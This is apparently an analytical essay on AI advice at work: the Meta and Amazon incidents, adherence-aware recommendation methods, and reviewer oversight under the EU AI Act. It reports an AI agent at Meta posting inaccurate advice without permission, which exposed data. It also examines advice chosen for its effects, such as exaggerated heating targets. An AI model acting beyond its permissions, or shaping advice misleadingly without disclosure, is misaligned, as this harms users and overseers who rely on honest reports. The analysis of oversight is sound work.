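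The employee at Meta could have sent the colleague one message asking whether anyone had read the bot's answer. The employee would then have learned that nobody had vouched for the advice, but not that it was wrong. Trying the change on a copy of the system without real data would have been more informative, if the employee had thought to check who could see what. The user in the fusion generator story also tested his machine, but only for power. Comparing the list of people with access before and after the change might have ended the exposure within minutes, though it would not have prevented it.

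Whether such a check is worth making depends on the stakes. If the advice would cause a serious incident with probability $p$, the check catches such advice with probability $q$, and the incident costs $L$, a check that costs $c$ is worthwhile when

$$p\,q\,L > c$$

Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and catches four out of five dangerous answers. If one answer in 200 is dangerous, checking every answer is worthwhile if an incident does more damage than losing about 63 hours of staff time. An incident that loses 120,000 orders surely does far more damage than that. But if only one answer in 20,000 is dangerous, the threshold rises to 6,250 hours, and an engineer who checked every answer would waste a lot of time.

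So the engineer needs to recognise which changes are dangerous, and that knowledge was probably missing in both cases. The employee at Meta evidently did not realise that the change would open up the data, and the agent's answer either left this out or did not make it clear. At Amazon, the tool had old information about the system, and the engineer either did not know it was old or did not think it mattered. Somebody else at each company probably had this knowledge, such as the person who managed the permissions or the team that had changed the system without updating the wiki, but neither the tool nor the engineer seems to have consulted them.

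### Whether to blame the engineer or the tool

Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". He added that the employee knew from the footer that the answer came from a bot, and that the employee's own reply in the thread showed this. Futurism describes this as shifting the blame to human error.

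It is odd to expect the engineer to have "known better" if the engineer was the person who had asked the question, because people ask questions on a forum when they don't know the answer. The criticism that the engineer should have done "other checks" is fairer, since it does seem careless to act on a bot's unverified answer in a system that holds sensitive data. But a footer that appears under every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, and in experiments people often miss a machine's errors even when their only task is to check its work.

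Clayton also pointed out that a human could have posted the same bad advice. Amazon had made a similar argument about a brief interruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025, which the Financial Times had attributed to AI. Amazon said the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual changes.

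That is true, but it does not show that the AI tools made no difference. Suppose an AI tool gives dangerous advice half as often as a colleague does, but engineers act on its advice three times as often because it is always available. They would then act on 50% more dangerous advice than before. Neither company has published how often its AI tools are wrong, how often engineers follow them, or how often advice from colleagues and old wiki pages led to outages before the tools existed. The two incidents show that a single wrong answer can get past an experienced company's safeguards, but they do not establish that AI advice has made such failures more common, particularly as journalists hear about severe failures and not about the answers that worked.

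Other critics point to the pressure on staff. Roytburg notes that Amazon has pushed its engineers to adopt AI tools while laying off about 30,000 corporate workers since October 2025. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, quotes Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, who objects to "speed for its own sake" rather than to AI. He thinks tools that produce more code faster may disrupt how companies check it. For example, if engineers produce 50% more changes and total review time stays the same, each change gets a third less review time.

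Roytburg also mentions an analysis of 164,000 workers by the software company ActivTrak, in which time for focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9% after people adopted AI tools. Engineers need that kind of time to check an unfamiliar change. Still, nothing published about either incident indicates that the engineer was in a hurry or felt obliged to use the tool.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a person can take the blame for an automated system's failure even when they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish says this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

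Her main early example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble started and had kept the reactor running.

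Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks of the accident. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Clayton's argument has the same form. Both claims may be correct, but each concerns only one of several necessary causes. The Meta incident would also not have happened if the agent had given the right answer, or if Meta's systems had prevented one employee's change from exposing so much data.

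Elish's idea fits Meta's public statement quite well. Clayton emphasised what the engineer should have done and minimised the agent's part, although the agent had posted inaccurate advice without permission. The idea fits the incident itself less well, because the engineer had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who faced alarms and misleading instruments during an emergency. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the engineer had to act at once, and the engineer had an accurate warning in the footer about where the answer came from.

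Amazon's case is more mixed. The company calls the engineer's action "user error" and says the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account that an AI tool gave inaccurate advice. But it also says its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have. This puts part of the blame on Amazon's engineering, which a company would avoid if it were using its engineer purely as a crumple zone. Neither company publicly named its engineer, and there are no reports of punishment, so neither engineer seems to have borne the legal and personal consequences that most concern Elish.

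### Remedies, announced and disputed

Meta has said little about its response. Techzine reports that the company considers further measures necessary. The Tech Portal reports, without naming a source, that Meta revoked the unintended permissions and reviewed how it deploys agents.

Requiring an engineer's approval before an agent posts would restore the missing check on the forum, but it would not protect someone who asks the agent directly. Nik Kairinos, the head of an AI safety company, says in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no special access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted it. Kairinos has a commercial interest in such warnings, but he is right that restricting the agent's own permissions would not have prevented this incident. Limiting what any one employee can expose without a second approval might have prevented it, wherever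 the advice came from.

Amazon says it fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would also need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Rogelberg, and its public statement also denies any new approval requirement for engineers working with AI tools. Wharton nevertheless presents the extra senior reviews as fact.

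Business Insider separately reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems. According to NDTV's summary, engineers must get two people to review each change, record it in an approval tool and pass automated checks. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* also describes stricter reviews and more documentation. These rules would be consistent with Amazon's denial if they applied to everyone who changes these systems, with or without AI. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, called the measures "controlled friction" and, according to CNBC, acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI were not fully established.

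A second reviewer adds much less if both reviewers rely on the same outdated wiki. A reviewer from the team that runs the system would probably help more than two who know it only from the wiki.

Requiring more reviewers would not have stopped the 5 March change either if its author could bypass the approval process. Automated checks are more promising in that case, provided nobody can deploy a change without passing them.

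Wharton recommends making AI tools cite up-to-date sources and giving companies a way to reverse a bad change quickly. With a link and an edit date beside each answer, checking the wiki would have taken almost no effort, although an engineer who had settled into a routine might soon stop looking at them. A quick way to reverse changes would help even then, because an engineer who never doubted the advice can still see that delivery times at checkout are wrong. It would help less at Meta, where people would still know what they had seen before the permissions were restored.

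## Computing advice for people who follow it only in part

The remedies at Meta and Amazon mostly try to make people handle advice more carefully. Another approach takes people's behaviour as given and changes the advice. Software that recommends actions usually calculates the plan that is best if the operator follows all of it. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) show that such a plan can be bad advice for an operator who will follow only part of it, and they give a way to compute a better one.

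### A repair that is dangerous to leave half done

Suppose an engineer has a leaking pump. Without advice he would patch it, which is worth 50. Taking the pump apart and fitting a new type of seal is worth 100. But if he takes it apart and then puts back the old seal out of habit, he ruins the pump and loses 100. He follows each recommendation with probability $\theta$ and otherwise does what he would have done anyway.

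Once he has taken the pump apart, the expected value of the job is

$$100\,\theta - 100\,(1-\theta) = 200\,\theta - 100$$

This is more than the 50 from a patch only if $\theta$ is above 0.75. He may also ignore the advice to take the pump apart, in which case he patches it and gets 50. So recommending the new seal is worth $\theta(200\theta - 100) + (1-\theta)\,50$, which is also more than 50 only if $\theta$ is above 0.75.

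| Adherence | Value once the pump is in pieces | Value of recommending the new seal | Value of recommending the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 90% | 80 | 77 | 50 |
| 75% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 20 | 32 | 50 |
| 40% | −20 | 22 | 50 |
| 20% | −60 | 28 | 50 |

The advice to fit the new seal does the most harm at moderate adherence. An engineer who ignores nearly all of the advice rarely takes the pump apart, so he rarely ruins it. If managers raised adherence from 20% to 40% without changing the advice, results would get slightly worse.

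All this assumes that the engineer decides separately at each step whether to follow the advice. Suppose instead that 60% of engineers follow all the advice and 40% ignore all of it. Recommending the new seal is then worth 80 on average, not 32, because nobody leaves the job half done. Average adherence is 60% in both cases, but the new seal is now the better recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's result for random adherence requires choices at different times to be independent. Their method would wrongly recommend the patch to this group if it used only the average adherence.

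### The general method

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe the operator's problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of decisions. It lists the possible situations, called states, and the actions available in each. For every state and action, it gives the reward and the chance that each state comes next. "Markov" means these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

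The operator has a baseline policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and the system recommends another, $\pi_{\text{alg}}$. What the operator actually does is a mixture of the two:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

The system should recommend the policy that makes this mixture perform best, which may not be the policy that would perform best on its own. To find it, a computer solves a version of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the states that can follow it. If $b(s)$ is the operator's usual action in state $s$, the equation is

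$$V(s) = \max_a \big[\,\theta\,Q(s,a) + (1-\theta)\,Q(s,b(s))\,\big]$$

where

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \lambda V(s')\,\big]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. It is the immediate reward $r$ plus the value $V$ of the next state, which the discount factor $\lambda$ reduces slightly because it comes later. The computer starts with rough values for $V$ and recalculates them until they stop changing, as in an ordinary problem of this kind. ACAS X computes its collision-avoidance advice in a similar way, using a model of how pilots respond.

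Only the first term in the brackets depends on the recommendation, so the system always recommends the action with the highest $Q$. Adherence affects this choice by changing the value of future states. For example, a dismantled pump is worth less if the engineer may put the old seal back, so taking it apart is a worse first step.

### What it costs to ignore adherence

In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, a doctor can stay with a familiar treatment or start a new one he is not used to prescribing. If he follows the advice perfectly, the new treatment does 10% better than baseline practice, at the discount factor they use for their charts. But their formula implies that it does worse than baseline whenever adherence is below 95%, and about 45% worse when adherence is just under 50%.

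They also prove that the loss has no upper limit. For any adherence strictly between 0 and 1, they can construct a problem in which the usual advice falls short of baseline practice by any chosen amount. But their proof gives the future more and more weight, which also increases what baseline practice earns, and in that example the loss never exceeds half of the baseline total. A harsher penalty for the wrong second step would remove this one-half limit.

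The losses are smaller in their two simulated problems, which are deciding when to repair a machine that wears out and deciding which dose of a drug to give as a patient's health changes.

| Baseline practice | Largest loss from ignoring adherence | When the usual advice is still best |
|---|---|---|
| Never repair the machine | 13.3% | Adherence of 88% or more |
| Repair it only after it breaks | 4.0% | Loses at most 0.5% if adherence is 35% or more |
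| Always give a low dose | 6.5% | Adherence of 82% or more |
| Always give a medium dose | 1.0% | Adherence of 51% or more |
| Always give a high dose | About 0% | Adherence of 20% or more |

The operator's behavior in the dangerous states seems to explain most of the variation. The best plan for an obedient doctor is a low dose for mild illness and a high dose for severe illness. Lapses from this plan do little harm when the doctor's default is always a high dose, because the sickest patients still get the right treatment, whereas a default of always giving a low dose leaves those patients undertreated.

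As adherence falls, the best advice stays the same over a range and then jumps to something else, as it does at 75% in the pump example. Near a jump, the two recommendations have nearly the same value, so a tiny error in estimating $\theta$ does little harm, but a larger error can do a lot. If a system recommends the new seal because it assumes adherence is at least 75%, but it is actually 65%, the engineer loses 13 compared with patching the pump.

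Designers can ignore adherence in some problems. If adherence is close enough to 100%, the best advice is the same as it would be under full adherence. Designers can also ignore adherence when decisions are unrelated, such as when a doctor treats a series of patients and the treatment of one has no effect on the next. Low adherence still wastes good advice in these problems, but the system should recommend the best action regardless. The system can also ignore adherence in any state from which baseline practice already gets the best possible result.

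### Estimating adherence from behaviour

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's basic method takes $\theta$ as known. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, estimate it while the system is running. Their estimate is the share of recommendations the operator has followed so far. After $n$ decisions, the system updates it with

$$\theta_{n+1} = \frac{n\,\theta_n + Y}{n+1}$$

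where $Y$ is 1 if the operator follows the next recommendation and 0 otherwise. An engineer who has followed seven of ten recommendations and then follows another moves from 70% to about 73%.

The system also learns the value of actions from experience, using a method called Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates of $Q$. After the operator takes action $u$ in state $x$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $x'$, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new one:

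$$r + \lambda\,\big[\,\theta \max_{u'} Q(x',u') + (1-\theta)\,Q(x',b(x'))\,\big]$$

Ordinary Q-learning uses only the highest estimated value among the next actions, as if the operator will take the best one. The adherence-aware version also gives some weight to what the operator usually does. Faros and colleagues prove that its estimates converge on the correct values. They illustrate the method with a numerical inventory problem and do not test it with people.

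This would be harder with real operators. Estimating an adherence of about 70% to within five percentage points takes over 300 observed decisions, and many people will never make that many with one adviser. The method also requires the system to know baseline practice in every state. Faros and colleagues suggest watching the operator beforehand, but an engineer who always patches his pumps never has one in pieces, so observers can't see what he would do with it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest a more cautious approach, planning for the worst baseline practice that seems plausible.

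They also point out that a system learns nothing about adherence when it recommends what the operator would have done anyway. If it starts with a low estimate of adherence and recommends only patches, it may never get evidence that the engineer would have followed better advice. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by assuming full adherence at first and lowering the estimate as evidence comes in. That works in theory, but early operators can be harmed while the estimate is still too high. At 40% adherence, 60% of the engineers who take a pump apart on the system's advice would ruin it.

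Adherence also changes over time, and the advice itself may change it. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick and Carpenter, 2026) studies apps that give patients daily treatment recommendations. It models a patient's capacity to engage with treatment as depending on what the app has recommended and how well the patient has kept up. An app might therefore do better to recommend an easy exercise today so that the patient is still taking part next week. Planning ahead like this brings large benefits for some types of patient, but simpler rules are good enough for others.

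A designer who cannot estimate $\theta$ well can use a lower limit instead. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if adherence lies in a range, the plan computed for the lowest adherence in that range has the best worst case. If an engineer's adherence is between 60% and 90%, the system should therefore recommend the patch. This protects the pump, but it gives up 27 if his adherence turns out to be 90%.

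### Slips are different from old habits

In this model, an operator who does not follow the advice does something familiar and fairly predictable. That describes an engineer who distrusts the new seal, but not one who intends to fit it and puts it in upside down.

Separate research on robots deals with actions that go wrong in execution. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, look for policies that still work when something interferes with the robot's movements. In one version of their model, an imaginary adversary takes over with probability $\alpha$ and performs the worst possible action, which is like a sudden push. In the other, the adversary always shifts the action somewhat, as extra weight might, so the robot performs $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar{a}$, where $a$ is the intended action and $\bar{a}$ is the adversary's.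 In this second version, if a parent means to give a child 5 ml, the adversary chooses 10 ml and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the child gets 5.5 ml.

When the only danger is that people revert to habit, an adviser can guarantee the baseline result by recommending baseline practice. Slips remove that guarantee because people also make them during familiar tasks. Suppose the engineer gets each step right 90% of the time and any slip, even during a patch, leads to an outcome worth −100. The patch is then worth 35 instead of 50, and the new seal is worth 62.

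Assuming the worst possible slip is too pessimistic for most human work. A parent who draws up the wrong dose usually gets close to the right one, and people notice many of their slips. The right remedy depends on the kind of error. If engineers who are told to fit a new seal go back to the old one out of habit, an adviser can recommend something closer to what they already do. If they put the new seal in upside down, a seal that fits only one way would help more than any change to the advice.

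*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a broader model that covers both. It gives the probability of every action for each recommendation in each situation, so it can represent habits, slips and misreadings. This model needs more data, because with ten possible actions the system must estimate ten probabilities for each of ten recommendations in every situation, instead of a single $\theta$.

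### Packers who choose a bigger box

The best evidence that this idea can work with real people comes from the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. To minimize wasted space, an algorithm there told packers which box to use for each order and how to arrange the items. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages.

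Some packers changed the recommended box because they knew better. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's account of the study, the algorithm did not account for whether items could fold or compress, so packers could sometimes fit an order into a smaller box. In other cases, packers switched to a larger box because the recommended arrangement was too complicated or they did not want to bother with it. Switching took time and used more material.

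Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which orders packers would switch to a larger box. For those orders, a new version of the algorithm recommended a larger box from the start. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018, according to a summary by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022).

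Packers switched to a larger box for 29.5% of targeted packages with the old algorithm and 23.8% with the new one, and the average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. The drop in packing time is more convincing, because overrides could fall without anyone packing differently. A packer who would have used the larger box anyway counts as overriding the old algorithm but as following the new one.

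The time saved is modest across the whole warehouse. Under the old algorithm, packers switched to a larger box for 29.5% of the targeted packages. If they overrode 5.8% of all recommendations during the experiment too, at most about a fifth of packages can have been targeted. Overall packing time would then have fallen by around 1% at most, or somewhat more if the targeted packages took longer than average. That can still be worth a lot to a company of this size. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, an article from the business school of one of the researchers, puts the potential saving at over $2.6 million a year, with the savings from fewer delays outweighing the cost of bigger boxes.

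The new algorithm also used bigger boxes than necessary for many orders. With the old one, packers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages, so most of these orders would have gone into a smaller box without any adjustment. A more accurate prediction would waste less cardboard. Surprisingly, packers still moved to a larger box for nearly a quarter of targeted packages when the recommendation was already larger. Perhaps the adjustment was too small for some orders, or some packers go up a size whatever the algorithm recommends. In the second case, they are reacting to the recommendation, whereas Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model assumes that people revert to a fixed baseline practice.

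### When the operator knows something the system does not

Adapting to overrides is a mistake if the overrides are right. In their main analysis, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume that the system has a correct model of the problem, so departures from its best plan can only do harm. They drop that assumption in a variant of the doctor example, where the doctor's usual second step is better than the recommended one. At any adherence between 5% and 100%, a mixture of his policy and the system's does better than either policy alone. The doctor tries the new treatment because the system recommends it, then improves on the plan by taking his usual second step.

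Field evidence suggests that some overrides help and others hurt. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite an experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71% of a forecasting tool's recommendations and profitability fell by almost 6%. But overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing. The tool had little sales history for these products, and the merchants apparently had information it lacked. A single $\theta$ would count both kinds of override as the same lack of adherence.

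Sun and colleagues avoided some of this problem by predicting only switches to larger boxes, which left packers free to use a smaller one when they saw that a coat would fold. A designer could go further and use the override as information. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026), on medical treatment, points out that doctors may notice things that never enter the data, and so can outperform even an algorithm trained on perfect experiments. Its method follows the doctor's choices up to a certain time, then switches to an algorithm that takes those choices into account. The doctor no longer decides after the switch, so this remedy gives up the advisory arrangement it was meant to improve. Recording the doctor's preferences after that point would also be difficult, since people have little reason to think hard about a choice that will not take effect.

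*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system that leaves more to the person. It removes some of the possible actions, and the operator chooses among the rest. For the pump, it could rule out putting the old seal back and leave everything else to the engineer. This is easy in software that controls which buttons appear, but an adviser can't remove actions that are available at a workbench.

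### Whether tailored advice is honest

Someone who asks for advice usually wants to know what would be best to do. A system that adjusts for disobedience instead gives the advice that will lead to the best result, which may not describe the best action. How misleading this is depends on how people depart from the advice.

When adherence is the same for every recommendation, the system still recommends the best next step, given what the operator is likely to do later. "Patch the pump" is good advice for an engineer with 60% adherence, but a careful colleague who would have finished the job gets 50 instead of 100 when the system bases its advice on average adherence.

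If people are more likely to follow some recommendations than others, a system that accounts for this may not tell them which option is best. Suppose one treatment would improve on patients' usual care by 10 points but only 30% would accept it, while another would improve on it by 6 points and 80% would accept it. The average gain is 3 points from recommending the first and 4.8 from recommending the second, so the system recommends the second even to patients who would have accepted the first.

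Exaggerating the advice to compensate is worse still. If a household always sets its heating two degrees above the advice, a system with a target of 19 degrees will recommend 17. Anyone who follows that recommendation will be cold. If the household discovers the adjustment, it may start adding four degrees, which makes the system's estimate of the household's behaviour wrong.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) argues for designing recommendations around their effect on people's decisions, because assistants that only predict outcomes have repeatedly failed to improve those decisions. This is a good reason to study the effects of advice, but choosing advice by its effects can also favour false explanations, as Yudkowsky warned.

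Giving no recommendation is sometimes an honest alternative. Chen and colleagues let the system do this, which they call "deferring", and apply a small penalty each time it gives advice. The system then advises only where this improves the expected result by at least the penalty, compared with never advising the operator. It gives no advice when the operator is already doing well or would ignore it. For the engineer who would abandon the job, silence has the same result as recommending a patch, and the system doesn't have to call the patch the best repair. But people may read silence as approval, which is a form of automation bias.

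The system could also explain that the new seal is the better repair only for someone who will fit it once the pump is apart. If 60% of engineers always follow advice and 40% never do, this explanation would help those who know which group they are in. It would help less if every engineer has a 40% chance of going back to the old seal, since few people expect to abandon a plan when they start it. A longer answer also gives the operator more to sort through, and many users of medical chatbots made mistakes at that step.

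Tailoring the recommendations did little to mislead Alibaba's packers. The company had never wanted the smallest possible box however long packing took, so the new recommendation was arguably closer to its actual goal, and packers lost nothing by believing it. But a patient who gets a weaker treatment because other people refused the stronger one is worse off, and cannot object to that choice if nobody mentions it.

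## Human oversight as a legal requirement, and what reviewers can check

AI advice can be wrong even when it allows for people's lapses, so someone has to catch the errors. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, makes someone responsible for this. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

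### What Article 14 asks for

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes two groups of high-risk systems. The first is stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and the second is AI inside products that product-safety law already covers. An assistant that suggests discounts to a milk seller would probably belong to neither group, but software that recommends treatments could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device.

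Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, divides the work between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the deployer to take, in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

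- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar

The Act links automation bias particularly to advisory systems, which provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons" (human beings). Automation bias is the only bias Article 14 mentions. The article requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it, and a reviewer who is aware of the bias can still approve a wrong recommendation.

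*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can warn about the bias but cannot stop a hospital from giving reviewers only 30 seconds per case.

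The Act does not specify how many errors an effective overseer should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. The most concrete rule in Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

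### Adding a person to a more accurate machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' $g = 0.64$, where $g$ is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$).

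The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's own ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same kind of participants, the same screen design and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

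| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Giving people the AI's explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference.

In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an overseer of an advisory system would. Adding a person made average results worse where the AI outperformed the person. AI has become much more accurate at many tasks since 2023, so more overseers may now work with systems that outperform them. If the pattern still holds, adding those overseers makes results worse on average.

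However, the experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Among studies that showed people the AI's explanations, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone when participants got feedback ($g = 0.30$), and worse when they didn't ($g = -0.31$). Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

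This evidence is tentative. None of the studies randomly varied the feedback, and the estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 of the 370 results, and the true effect could be zero. Many real overseers also get little feedback. A recruiter who rejects an applicant on an AI's advice never learns how well that person would have done the job.

Overseers can also trust AI too little. In Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Alex Moehring of Purdue University describes an experiment with over 225 radiologists. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but seeing its assessments did not improve their average accuracy. They gave the AI too little weight overall, and when its assessments were uncertain, they did worse than with no advice.

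The radiologists also counted the same evidence twice. Suppose a shadow on a chest X-ray moves a radiologist from even odds to 3 to 1 in favour of pneumonia. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 3 to 1. If it has found nothing else, the odds should stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A radiologist who treats the AI's report as new evidence arrives at 9 to 1, or 90%. Training that warned only about relying too much on AI would not correct this double counting, and it could make radiologists neglect good advice even more.

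### When professionals get wrong advice

Several researchers have deliberately given professionals wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest of these experiments. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

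| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got over half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table does not show how they would have done without suggestions, so part of each drop in accuracy may be the loss of useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect advice did harm, pushing their accuracy significantly below their baseline without suggestions.

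Working conditions can affect how much reviewers rely on AI. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the AI's predictions influenced professionals' final judgements more under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, though the researchers warn that this can lead them to ignore accurate advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A screen that lets a reviewer approve advice with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it may therefore encourage approval.

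Some evidence is more favourable to oversight. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas several of the others used online workers with no stake in the answer. The mammogram readers were experts at a familiar task, but their decisions did not affect any patients.

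*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They usually caught these fabrications, and working with AMIE led to fewer errors overall. This is encouraging, although the cardiologists often described the fabrications as mild, and the 6.5% excludes any they missed.

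### One reviewer and 1,000 recommendations

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the good ones. The reviewer stops 12 wrong recommendations, but operators carry out the other eight. The reviewer also blocks 49 of the 980 good ones, so only about one in five of the 61 rejections is correct.

This reviewer lowers accuracy. The system alone is right 980 times. With the reviewer, the outcome is right 943 times, because 931 good recommendations go ahead and the reviewer stops 12 wrong ones. An experiment that scored accuracy would show a loss, like the losses Vaccaro and colleagues found where the AI was better than the person.

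But review cuts the number of wrong recommendations that people carry out from 20 to eight, and Article 14 aims to reduce harm, not to raise average accuracy. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, review is worthwhile if carrying out a wrong recommendation does more than about four times as much harm as blocking a good one ($49/12$). That is surely true of a dose that could kill a patient. It is much less clear when the system recommends people for jobs, because rejecting a good applicant harms that person too.

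The balance changes as the system improves, even if the reviewer stays equally good.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Wrong ones caught | Wrong ones carried out | Good ones blocked | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 75% |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 49 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 49.9 | 2% |

In the last row, the review is justified only if a wrong recommendation does about 42 times as much harm as blocking a good one. Blocking does less harm if a rejection only sends the recommendation for a second look.

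A second reviewer who must also approve each recommendation would catch more errors. If the second reviewer is as good as the first and independent, only about three of the 20 wrong recommendations get through, but the two reviewers block about 96 good ones. If the nuclear engineers' formula is applied with high dependence between the reviewers, between five and six wrong ones get through. The Act's requirement for separate verification of biometric matches is sensible because a second person who has already seen the first one's answer catches fewer errors.

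### Why vigilance falls as the system improves

Reviewers are unlikely to stay as alert when errors become rare. If two recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, someone who reviews 100 a day gets a wrong one about once a week. Nearly all of this reviewer's rejections are mistakes, which annoy colleagues, and the reviewer learns to reject less often. Pilots can similarly learn to respond less to collision warnings after many needless ones.

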